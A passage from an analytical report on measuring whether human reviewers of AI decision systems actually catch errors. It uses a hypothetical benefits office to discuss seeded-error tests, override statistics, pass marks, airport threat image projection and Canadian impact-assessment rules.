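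The evidence favours Green's position over outright repeal. It undermines the assumption that a human reviewer makes a bad system acceptable, but a team that corrects two-thirds of the errors and rarely overturns a correct answer is too useful to discard. The office has to find out whether a particular team can do that.

### Is a trained person with authority enough?

The physicians in Pakistan would have met a standard that required only a trained person with authority to override the AI. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who knew about the bias and made every final choice themselves, probably would have met it too. Both groups let through much of what an overseer is supposed to stop. Training and authority may still be necessary, but they guarantee almost nothing about the share of errors an overseer will catch.

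Like DLA Piper, *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that overseers need time, information and independence. It does not measure the effect of its conditions, so an office could meet all five conditions and still have caseworkers who miss half the errors.

The office also cannot take a catch rate from the research, because the rates vary too widely. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer on about 20% of the AI's errors and the knee clinicians on about 67%. At those rates, the benefits office would miss about 40 or 17 errors a week, respectively. The caseworkers' own impressions are not a reliable measure either, since the knee clinicians did not notice that the AI had misled them and the programmers felt confident about defective code. The office needs to observe its own caseworkers on outputs known to be wrong, for example by seeding errors, and to count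 the correct recommendations they wrongly change. It would also have to repeat this test when the provider releases a better version, because caseworkers who improved on the old system's recommendations may make the new system's worse.

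## How can an organisation show that its oversight works?

The benefits office could give an auditor three kinds of evidence about its caseworkers. Documents describe how oversight should work, and operating records show what the caseworkers did. Performance tests show how often the caseworkers get the right result on cases where the office already knows the answer.

| Evidence | Examples | What it can establish | What could still be wrong |
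|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Procedures, job descriptions, training certificates | Caseworkers have the authority to override and should see the full file | Nobody follows the procedure |
| Operating records | Logs of signatures, overrides and time spent | Caseworkers changed 49 recommendations last week | The changes were mistakes |
| Performance tests | Seeded errors, claims that a second person decides again | Caseworkers catch a certain share of a certain kind of error | They miss other kinds, or do worse when nobody is testing them |

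Dissanayake and colleagues similarly distinguished perceived, behavioural and effective oversight in their study of programmers working with an AI agent. They measured perceived oversight by asking participants how confident and thorough they had been, and behavioural oversight by observing whether participants looked for evidence beyond the agent's first output. They counted oversight as effective only if the participant found a planted defect and dealt with it.

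### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of oversight to fall somewhere between simple checklists and full experiments. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap and resembles what auditors already do, but an organisation could pass even if its overseers caught no errors. The list could also grow indefinitely, with further items on overseers' skills or the length of their shifts.

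In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. This measures what the law is trying to achieve, but the results may not apply to another workplace. Running the experiment also requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, which small businesses may be unable to afford. But without concrete standards, Langer and colleagues warn, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always argue afterwards that its own arrangement was the best possible.

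They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That would save money, but it would miss organisations whose checklist results are clear but misleading. The physicians in Pakistan would have passed a checklist easily. The harm that missed errors could cause would be a better reason to run an experiment than an unclear checklist result.

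The experiment can also be smaller than most research, because the benefits office only needs to know whether its own caseworkers catch this system's errors. A more general question, such as which kind of explanation helps overseers, can take several studies.

Some current checklists rely almost entirely on documents. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 of the AI Act into questions such as who is responsible for oversight and whether overseers have adequate training to recognise risks. An employer could answer both from job descriptions and course records without watching a recruiter deal with a bad ranking.

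The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, calls for a maximum workload per shift, a record and analysis of every override, and periodic tests of how well people decide without the system. Auditors should examine a defined share of the decision logs, such as 10%, covering both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The organisation should also regularly inject anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided this harms nobody and does not worsen the operators' performance.

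The EDPS wrote the checklist to help EU institutions assess themselves and says it is not a formal compliance test. The checklist sets no pass marks, so it would be poorly suited to that use. An office could satisfy the workload item with a limit as high as 300 claims per shift, and could satisfy the anomaly item even if its caseworkers missed nearly every anomaly.

In its audit toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to document a test plan with the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. If the benefits office wrote such a plan before testing its caseworkers, it could not easily reinterpret a poor result as a good one, although it would still choose the targets itself.

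### What operating records can show

Computers can check some records with little effort. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, flags log entries that lack required details, such as the time, the output or the operator's identity. It also compares the stated retention period with the Act's six-month minimum. A program could run these checks on every claim the office has handled.

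A complete log can still be poor evidence that oversight works. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered a record without establishing the fact that matters legally. In the benefits office, that fact might be whether the caseworker read the file. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice.

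*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes more informative measures. It pairs each condition for effective review with an indicator that should make failure visible. Ghanem developed these measures for software security and has not tested them in an experiment, but the benefits office could adapt them.

| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | A warning sign in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
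| Competence | Catch rate on seeded faults without the machine's help | Caseworkers miss turnover entered as income even when they decide the claim alone |
| Time | Median review time against the time available, and the length of the queue | A proper reading takes 15 minutes, but the median is 40 seconds |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records | The tax return was not available when the caseworker signed |
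| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded faults over time, and override rate against the machine's error rate | The catch rate falls from 80% in January to 50% in June |

The indicators for competence and vigilance need performance tests, because ordinary records don't show which errors a caseworker missed. Review time is useful mainly as a warning. A median of 40 seconds is strong evidence that caseworkers are not reading the files, but they could still be missing errors at a median of 15 minutes. Review can also become faster without becoming less accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking an AI agent's work and found that people located errors faster and felt more confident, with no meaningful change in accuracy.

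### Why the override rate is not enough

Overseers override two kinds of output: wrong ones that they catch and correct ones that they mistakenly change. If *e* is the error rate, *h* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, then

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In the benefits office, *e* is 5%. Suppose the caseworkers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct recommendations. They override 30 wrong recommendations and 19 correct ones each week, for an override rate of 4.9%. A second team that catches no errors but wrongly changes 5.2% of the correct recommendations has the same override rate. The first team leaves 39 wrong decisions a week (20 missed and 19 new), while the second leaves 99, almost twice as many as the system would make alone.

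The office could learn more by having a second person decide the 49 overridden claims again. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 12 hours and show which changes were right. But it would not show how many errors remained among the 951 recommendations the caseworkers left unchanged.

A random sample of all claims would include only a few of those errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a batch in which 2% of items are defective. A sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. The benefits system makes more errors, but a 10% sample of a week's claims would still contain only about five wrong recommendations, and missing one would change the measured catch rate by 20 points.

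An override rate of zero is more informative. If caseworkers catch 60% of errors and never change a correct recommendation, they override 3% of claims. The chance that they override none of 200 claims is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. An auditor who saw no overrides in 200 claims could therefore be fairly sure that the catch rate was well below 60%. The auditor could not conclude that the team caught no errors, because a team that caught 20% of them would still have about a 13% chance of overriding none of the 200 claims.

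Ghanem goes further, arguing that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work. That is reasonable over a long period but too harsh for a short one. A caseworker who catches 60% of errors still has a 54% chance of making no overrides in 20 claims. The conclusion also depends on the error rate. If the system were wrong only 0.5% of the time, a team with the same catch rate would have about a 55% chance of making no overrides in 200 claims.

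### Testing with seeded errors

In a seeded-error test, the office plants errors and counts how many the caseworkers correct. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends this test where natural errors are too rare to rely on, using cases that the reviewers have not seen before and that other people have independently judged.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, describes how to build test cases. The tester independently establishes the right answer, keeps a verified copy of the case and makes one known change to another copy. At a benefits office, for example, two senior caseworkers could separately decide an old claim. If they agreed, the office could change the identifying details and add a recommendation that wrongly treats business turnover as personal income. A caseworker would pass the test only by correcting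 the decision.

The number of seeded errors depends on the catch rate that the office wants to demonstrate. Suppose the test allows no misses. If a caseworker's true catch rate is *p*, and the seeded errors are similar and independent, the probability of catching all *n* of them is *p*ⁿ. The office wants a caseworker with a catch rate of *p* or lower to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so it needs *p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

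*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*).

| Catch rate to demonstrate with 95% confidence | Seeded errors, with no misses | Reading time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | About 7 hours |
| 95% | 59 | About 15 hours |
| 99% | 299 | About 75 hours |

If a caseworker catches all 29 errors, that is good evidence that they catch at least 90% of errors, but missing one does not show that their rate is below 90%. A caseworker who catches 95% of errors would still miss at least one of the 29 about 77% of the time. An office that disciplined everyone who missed one would punish many good caseworkers.

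A longer test that allows some misses is fairer. With 200 seeded errors and up to 12 misses allowed, someone who catches 90% of errors would pass less than 5% of the time, but someone who catches 95% would pass about 80% of the time. The test would take 50 hours of reading, so the office might test its caseworkers as a team. The team result could hide one weak caseworker, so the office should also look at each person's misses.

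The office has to set the number of errors in the test and the number of permitted misses in advance. If it repeated the 29-error test until a caseworker passed, someone who catches 90% of errors would have a 38% chance of passing within ten attempts.

Seeded errors alone do not measure false overrides, so the test also needs correct recommendations. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* combines the two results in a measure from signal detection theory called *d′*, or "d-prime":

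*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who overrides wrong and correct outputs equally often has a *d′* of zero, however many outputs they override. With a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2%, *d′* is about 2.3. In the paper's example, 100 wrong and 100 correct cases give a standard error of about 0.25, so the true value could easily be half a point higher or lower. *d′* is convenient for comparing teams, but the office should still report *h* and *f* separately because wrongly refusing a benefit and wrongly paying one have different consequences.

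### Projected threat images at airports

Airports have used a form of seeded-error testing, called threat image projection, for decades. It adds stored X-ray images of guns, bombs or knives to the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener responds. The US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing the technology in 2000 in the hope of making screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

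The European Union's aviation security rules (2023) forbid any sign that a projected image is coming. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals the projected image. National authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date, and the system must keep each screener's results for at least 12 months. If an airport uses projection as on-the-job training, its library must contain at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. Each screener's performance must be evaluated every six months, and the results guide further training. A European Union regulation later amended some of the provisions on training and recertification.

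*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers almost 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It also covers 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on projected images also did better in the covert tests. A projection score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

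However, screeners found 79% of the real items in covert tests, less than their average on projected images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90% of projected images probably won't detect 90% of actual threats. Scores on projected images are therefore better for comparing screeners, or following one team over time, than for estimating how many threats get through.

Even comparing screeners with each other takes many images. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a result can affect someone's job, which took 214 images on average. These figures apply to ranking screeners, whereas the 29-error test shows only whether a screener is above a chosen level.

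The test also became less informative as scores rose. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 images in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because so many screeners had near-perfect scores. The data could not show whether they had become better at finding threats or had only learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

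Unrealistic images are another weakness. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their airport and judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was more common when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%). A screener could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons and still get a high score.

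The airport system could not measure false alarms either, because it recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners reject many ordinary bags for good reasons, such as too much liquid. Buser and colleagues suggest using complete images of prepared bags, some of them harmless, so that an airport can count both misses and false alarms.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that no comparable test of the people who review alerts from AI monitors has been run or made public. It proposes seeding flaws throughout AI agents' work and counting those that both the monitors and the people miss. In another precedent, medical laboratories test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

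### Seeding errors in live work

AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, would confine deliberate errors to test environments because they could become real ones. Airports use deliberate errors during ordinary work, which gives better evidence of normal performance.

The benefits office could avoid most of that risk by inventing the claimants and programming the system to discard their claims before anyone sends a letter or payment. The seeded claims should otherwise follow the normal route. If the system approves some claims automatically, an error that never reaches a caseworker should count as a miss for the whole process. The office should also check that an override changes the final decision.

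Caseworkers should know that the office seeds errors, but not which claims contain them. The screeners in Buser's study also knew about the monitoring. Knowing this may make people more careful. The additional errors may also help, because people are less likely to detect rare targets. If the office added 20 claims with seeded errors to 1,000 weekly claims, the share of wrong recommendations would rise from 5% to 6.9%. Claimants would benefit if seeding kept caseworkers alert, but the office could not assume that the measured catch rate would last if it stopped seeding.

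To check whether the seeded errors are realistic, the office can divide caseworkers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently seeded ones, as Ghanem proposes. Suppose a second person decides a random 10% of claims again for ten weeks and finds 50 of the system's own errors, 20 of which caseworkers had missed. If caseworkers missed only 10% of the seeded errors, the ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4. The seeded errors may be too easy, or caseworkers may be making the same mistakes as the system, for example by trusting the same faulty income record. In either case, the 90% catch rate on seeded errors would greatly overstate how many of the system's own errors caseworkers catch.

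### When nobody knows the right answer

Seeding an error in a test claim requires knowing the right answer, and discretionary decisions may not have one. The office could ask three experienced people to decide each test claim separately and use only the claims on which they agree. This would work for many arithmetic and eligibility errors, but it would exclude the borderline claims on which caseworkers probably differ most, so the catch rate would not apply to those claims.

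For those claims, the office could assess how the caseworker reached the decision by checking whether they opened the relevant evidence, considered the claimant's explanation and gave a reason that the rules allow. The EDPS checklist also calls for records of how often operators agree with each other. Frequent disagreement would suggest the office needs clearer criteria, but agreement would not prove that the caseworkers were right, since they might share a mistaken belief.

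Fairness is a further problem because, as Langer and colleagues note, it has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. The office could give caseworkers pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality and see whether their decisions differ. This would test for one kind of discrimination, but it would not reveal a rule that treated everyone identically and still disadvantaged one group. A caseworker might not be able to notice such a rule from individual claims, so someone would have to examine results across the whole caseload.

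### When to test again

A test result applies only to the people and the system version tested. The EDPS advises organisations to re-evaluate oversight whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control that an organisation must validate as part of the workflow and revalidate when defined triggers occur. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat experiments after updates or staff changes.

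Repeating the old test may not be enough, because seeded errors only measure how well people detect the kinds of error that the office seeded, and a new version may make different ones. Suppose an update fixes the problem with self-employed income but makes the system confuse claimants who share a name. The caseworkers could still catch 95% of the old income errors without ever checking a claimant's date of birth. After a major update, the office should first examine a sample of the new system's outputs to find out how it fails, and then seed those errors.

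A 200-error test after every minor update would take a lot of caseworkers' time. The office could instead seed about 20 errors a week, which would take around five hours and produce 80 results every four weeks. It could compare the catch rate before and after each update and run the full test if the rate fell sharply. With seven caseworkers, each would see only about three seeded errors a week, so it would take roughly ten weeks to collect 29 results for any one of them.

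## How is a pass mark chosen and justified?

Suppose a test shows that the benefits office's caseworkers catch 60% of the system's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct recommendations. The office could not use most current rules to decide whether that is good enough. The AI Act, the GDPR and the UK's test of meaningful involvement contain no minimum catch rate, so whoever sets one has to justify it.

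### Does review do more good than harm?

The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The ICO lists the opposite risk in its audit toolkit, which is that reviewers introduce errors that would not otherwise have existed. Together these suggest a very basic pass mark, that review must prevent more harm than it causes. For each recommendation, that means

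*h* × *e* × *M* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *V* + *C*.

*M* is the harm from a missed error, *V* is the harm from a false override, and *C* is the cost of reviewing one recommendation, all in the same units. The left side is the harm that caseworkers prevent by correcting errors. The right side is the harm they do by changing correct recommendations, plus the cost of their time.

These caseworkers correct 30 errors a week and create 19, which leaves 39 wrong decisions instead of 50. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and review costs nothing, the benefit disappears when caseworkers create as many errors as they correct:

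*f* = *h* × *e* / (1 − *e*) = 0.03 / 0.95 ≈ 3.2%.

With an error rate of 5%, the catch rate *h* must be more than 19 times *f*. If *f* stays at 2%, *h* must therefore exceed 38%.

The test becomes harder to pass as the system improves. If an update cut the error rate to 1%, *h* would have to be more than 99 times *f*. The same caseworkers would correct 6 errors a week and create about 20, leaving about 24 wrong decisions instead of the 10 the system would have made alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine, where AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning, although it adds that such studies don't reflect the full breadth of clinical practice.

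After such an update, the office could keep review by having a second caseworker confirm each override before it took effect. If the second caseworker blocked 90% of the false overrides and 10% of the right ones, about 7 wrong decisions would remain each week. Rereading the 26 overridden claims would take about six and a half hours.

The cost of review matters too. At the original error rate, the office spends 250 hours a week on review and avoids 11 wrong decisions, or about 23 hours for each. If an hour costs €30, review is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong decision is worth at least €680, which is plausible when a refusal leaves a family without rent money. Halving the false override rate to 1% would reduce the time to about 12 hours per wrong decision avoided, even if reviewers caught no more errors.

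### When some mistakes do more harm

A wrongful refusal can do much more harm than a wrongful payment. Suppose the office counts a wrongful refusal as three units of harm and a wrongful payment as one, and the system's 50 weekly errors are split equally between them. Without review, the errors do 100 units of harm. Caseworkers who catch 60% of each kind prevent 60 units.

The benefit then depends on what the 19 false overrides do. If they all turn correct refusals into payments, they add 19 units of harm, and the total falls from 100 to 59. If they all turn correct grants into refusals, they add 57 units, and the total falls only to 97. Two teams with the same catch rate and the same false override rate can therefore differ widely in benefit, with one reducing harm by 41 units and the other by only 3.

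The result also depends on who chooses the weights. Overpayments show up in the office's accounts, while claimants bear the loss from wrongful refusals, so the office has a reason to give those refusals too little weight. It should consult claimants and publish the weights before it tests anyone.

Passing this test shows that the caseworkers are worth keeping, but the system may still make too many errors to be worth using. If the system were wrong on 40% of claims, the same caseworkers would reduce 400 errors a week to 172. Review would pass easily, even though the office would still get more than one claim in six wrong.

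### Parity with qualified people

One way to judge the whole arrangement is to compare it with qualified people who decide the same cases without AI. Andrew Rochford, an Australian doctor and broadcaster who founded a technology company, proposed such a test in August 2026, as Tarre reported in *Doctor unveils AI governance test for human parity* (2026). He proposed it during a dispute over an algorithm that helps determine people's entitlement to aged care in Australia. Critics said there was no clear evidence that the algorithm reached the same conclusions as a qualified assessor.

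Under Rochford's proposal, an organisation gives experts a statistical sample of the cases the AI has decided, and they judge them without seeing the AI's answers. The organisation then calculates one agreement score for each class of decision. If the AI repeatedly disagrees with the experts, people take over that class of decisions while the organisation looks for the cause. If the experts disagree among themselves, the criteria may be unclear or the decision may be unsuitable for automation.

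The score should allow for agreement by chance. If 90% of claims deserve a grant, a system that granted every claim would agree with a perfect expert 90% of the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both are 90% for the system that grants everything, so its kappa is zero.

The experts' agreement with each other is a natural reference point. If two experts agree on 92% of claims, the office can't reasonably demand that the AI agree with each of them on 98%. But a parity test still requires the office to choose how far below 92% the AI may fall, and a sample of 400 claims would measure agreement only to within about three percentage points.

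A pass mark set at parity with human performance is only as good as the people in the comparison, so an AI could pass by matching the judgement of a biased team. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines in AI evaluation must be more rigorous and transparent to allow meaningful comparisons. Many organisations have never checked their own staff's decisions, and the Gradient Institute warns that without such checks they may be "in the dark" about how good those decisions are.

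An AI also gets a higher agreement score if it shares the experts' mistakes. If the experts get 4% of claims wrong, an AI that makes the same mistakes agrees with them every time, while a perfect AI agrees only 96% of the time. The office should therefore ask another expert to decide who was right in each disagreement.

Where AI outperforms people, parity with people may be too low a pass mark. In a legal research test by the evaluation company Vals AI, lawyers had a median score of 69% and four AI tools scored between 74% and 78% (Fortune, 2025). The best tool's score could have fallen by eight percentage points and still passed a parity test, but a firm using it would want to investigate long before then.

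Rochford's test measures the AI rather than the overseer, but the office could apply it to the decisions its caseworkers have signed. If unaided caseworkers would get 40 of the week's claims wrong, the current arrangement passes by one claim. If the office used the test to replace individual review, however, the unchecked decisions would count as solely automated under the UK's draft guidance, and the office would need the safeguards for automated decisions.

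Rochford compares the method to clinical trials, in which doctors test a treatment on a sample of patients. The comparison supports using a sample to estimate how often a system goes wrong, but sampling doesn't help a claimant outside the sample whose payslip the system misread.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A parity test sets no limit on the number of wrong decisions, because the people in the comparison might also make many. Safety engineers start from the risk that remains, which they often place in one of three bands: too high to accept, low enough to need no further work, or tolerable only if the organisation has made it "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, an organisation with a risk in the middle band must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. This test of gross disproportion comes from a 1949 English court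 case about a miner's death.

Suppose the office decides that it can never accept more than 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims and need not improve once it has fewer than 5. At 39, it is between these limits and has to consider what else it could do to reduce errors. A new screen that shows the tax return beside the recommendation would cost €20,000 and prevent ten more wrong decisions a week. That is about €38 for each wrong decision avoided in the first year, so the office should buy it.

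A second reading of every claim would take another 250 hours a week. If it prevented eight more wrong decisions a week, each would cost about €940 to avoid. If a wrong decision does €800 of harm on average, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the second reading. The stricter rule would require it, because €940 is not grossly more than €800.

The Gradient Institute similarly says that organisations should have little tolerance for the unintended risks of automated decisions and should reduce them as far as practical. It also identifies two weaknesses in calculations like the one above. Methods for quantifying AI risk are immature, and organisations with discretion have incentives to underestimate risk. If the office valued the harm from a wrong decision at €100, the second reading would look grossly expensive, so someone outside the office should check its estimate.

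### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government varies its requirements with the impact of the decision. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making is mandatory for federal institutions (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Like the EU AI Act, the Directive still applies when a human makes the final decision, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. An institution must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system in one of four levels.

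The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (*Progress on AI in government*). Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for managing AI risk in Canada. The score bands below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026. The other columns follow the amendments as proposed in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

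| Level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and easily reversible | The system may decide alone; humans check quality and can override | Assistant Deputy Minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and likely reversible | Same as Level I | Assistant Deputy Minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and possibly ongoing | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | Deputy Head |
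| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | Same as Level III | Treasury Board |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. The proposed amendments also called for review of the output's "accuracy and appropriateness", and for institutions to record human overrides and use them to identify problems. Neither text sets a catch rate for the human at any level.

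The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15%. Suppose a benefits system scores 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to about 81, or 48%, and it drops to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, so the office might earn the reduction without measuring its caseworkers' catch rate.

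For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave 30 points to a system that helps prioritise claims, under an older version of the tool. That put the system in Level I, one of the lower levels, so it could operate without direct human involvement in each decision.

It makes sense to demand more when a mistake would be severe or irreversible, but where to draw the boundaries is still a matter of judgement. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that officials have repeatedly revised the criteria and scoring and call the process a work in progress.

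A regulator could turn such levels into catch rates by keeping the total harm from missed errors constant across them. At the benefits office, a 60% catch rate leaves 20 missed errors a week. If each error did four times as much harm, caseworkers could miss only 5, so they would need a catch rate of 90%. This makes the difference between levels easier to defend, but someone still has to justify the starting figure of 60%.

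### A floor on time

A minimum review time is easier to check than a catch rate. If a caseworker handles 300 claims in a seven-hour day without a break, each claim gets 84 seconds. An auditor can work that out from the staff rota and the number of claims, without knowing which decisions were right.

The office could set a minimum review time by timing caseworkers on test claims with known answers. Suppose they catch 15% of errors when they spend two minutes on each claim, 60% at fifteen minutes and 62% at twenty-five. Fifteen minutes would be a reasonable minimum, because another ten would raise the share of errors caught by only two percentage points. Each caseworker could then handle 28 claims a day.

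The limit should apply to the day's caseload, not to each claim. A simple renewal may take three minutes, while a self-employed claimant's accounts may take forty. If the software blocked signatures for the first fifteen minutes of each claim, caseworkers would leave simple claims open and might have less time for difficult ones.

A time floor also shows when an organization is automating more decisions than its staff can check. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes a hypothetical insurer whose weekly output rises from 1,000 decisions to 5,000 after it introduces AI, while its review team stays the same size. The insurer checks a 10% sample, then 5%. Reviewing all 5,000 decisions at fifteen minutes each would take 1,250 hours a week, the work of about 36 full-time caseworkers. An insurer with a time floor would have to hire enough caseworkers, process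 fewer claims, or admit that it was automating some of its decisions.

A minimum review time can rule out arrangements that have no chance of working, though it cannot guarantee good review. If nobody can read a claim file in 84 seconds, the auditor can fail the office without a seeded-error test.

### Should every organisation face the same minimum?

Financial firms generally want requirements to vary with risk. Two banking trade groups, BPI and IIB, supported proportionality and safeguards based on "materiality and risk" in their response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation. They argued that firms need the flexibility to use AI against rapidly changing threats. The IIF, an international association of financial institutions, also wants firms' explanations of AI outputs to be proportionate to the risks of each use.

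A fixed pass mark can produce bad results. If the law required every overseer to catch 90% of errors, the benefits office would fail with its 60% catch rate and might go back to caseworkers without AI, who would make 40 wrong decisions a week instead of 39. Another office could pass with a 90% catch rate and a false override rate of 10%, and make 100 wrong decisions. A fixed mark could also impose an expensive test on an office that uses AI only to sort routine letters.

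Siva argues that proportionality presupposes a minimum, and proposes one without a number. The test is whether the trigger for human attention, the information the overseer sees and the means of stopping the system are each independent of the system. If the benefits office sent caseworkers only the claims on which the AI reported low confidence, a confident but wrong refusal would never reach them. Siva would treat that arrangement as part of the system rather than as oversight of it, and would expect the office to compensate for the lack of independence.

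A small bank can answer Siva's question as easily as a large one. Siva also wants each institution to define the evidence it relies on for every important use of AI. The FSB was due to publish its final report in October 2026, according to Financial Institutions News (2026).

The FSB's higher expectations of large institutions make sense if the concern is a crisis spreading from one bank to another. They are harder to justify for individual decisions, because a claimant wrongly refused by a small office loses as much as one refused by a large office. Small offices could reasonably do less paperwork or share a test, but their size is a poor reason to accept a lower catch rate.

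Siva is right that there has to be a minimum, but as the trade groups point out, a single number would not suit every use. A regulator could address both points by requiring every organisation to show that review does more good than harm, while letting the required catch rate vary with the system's error rate, the overseers' false overrides and the harm at stake. Canada already varies some requirements by level, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists others that apply at every level, including monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

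### Duties that error rates cannot excuse

A rights-based objection applies to all these calculations, because they let benefits to some people offset harm to others. Suppose the office stopped hearing claimants before refusing them and used the time to check more files. Wrong decisions might fall from 39 a week to 35. The change would pass the net-benefit test, but the office would still be denying hearings to claimants with a legal right to them. The office also could not justify discriminating against one nationality by pointing to better overall results.

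An average can hide unfair treatment even when nobody intends it. Suppose 40 of the week's 50 errors affect employees and 10 affect self-employed people. Caseworkers who catch 28 of the first group and 2 of the second catch 60% of the errors overall, but only 20% of those affecting self-employed people.

An office without a pass mark still refuses some people wrongly, but doesn't know how many. This answers the stronger objection that no office should declare any number of wrongful refusals acceptable. A right to a fair decision cannot mean a right to a caseworker who never makes a mistake, because no such caseworker exists. Numbers can also help protect rights by showing when claimants get a hearing in name only, as when caseworkers hear 500 claimants and never change a decision, even in test cases where the claimant's evidence should have changed it.

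The objection is a good reason not to use a single average as the whole standard. Hearings, reasons and freedom from discrimination should be separate requirements, so that an office that denies any of them fails, whatever its catch rate. The pass mark then applies to offices that meet all three requirements, and these offices should also report separate results for groups that the system may treat differently. Small groups take longer to test. With only ten errors a week in self-employed claimants' cases, the office would need to combine several weeks' results.

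### How people can game the mark

Once an office knows the pass mark, it may find easier ways to reach it than improving oversight. If the mark covers only the catch rate, caseworkers can reach it by overriding anything that looks slightly suspicious, so the mark has to limit false overrides too.

An office could also make the test easier to pass by planting errors that are easier to spot, choosing a favourable week, or lowering its estimate of the harm after seeing the results. To prevent this, someone outside the team should write the test cases, choose the dates and set the weights in advance. The regulator can publish the pass mark while keeping the cases secret.

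Gaming can begin before any test, when the office decides which requirements apply. Under Canada's scoring rules, an institution that doesn't know the answer to a question selects the lowest-scoring option. Suppose a system should score 88 risk points, or 52%, which puts it in Level III. If the institution loses four of those points on answers it doesn't know, the system falls just below 50% and into Level II. An institution can therefore reduce its obligations by not finding something out. Giving unknown answers the highest score would reverse that incentive.

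Vague standards do not avoid the problem. The UK's test of meaningful involvement sets no number, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that critics say it encourages token involvement. It is also harder to settle whether an office's involvement was "meaningful" than whether the office caught 12 errors out of 50.

Publication makes some of this harder. Canadian institutions must publish their impact assessments, so a claimants' group can challenge an answer that looks too low. A benefits office could likewise publish its catch rate, its false override rate, the weights it used and how many attempts it needed to pass the test.

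## What have courts and regulators treated as non-conformance?

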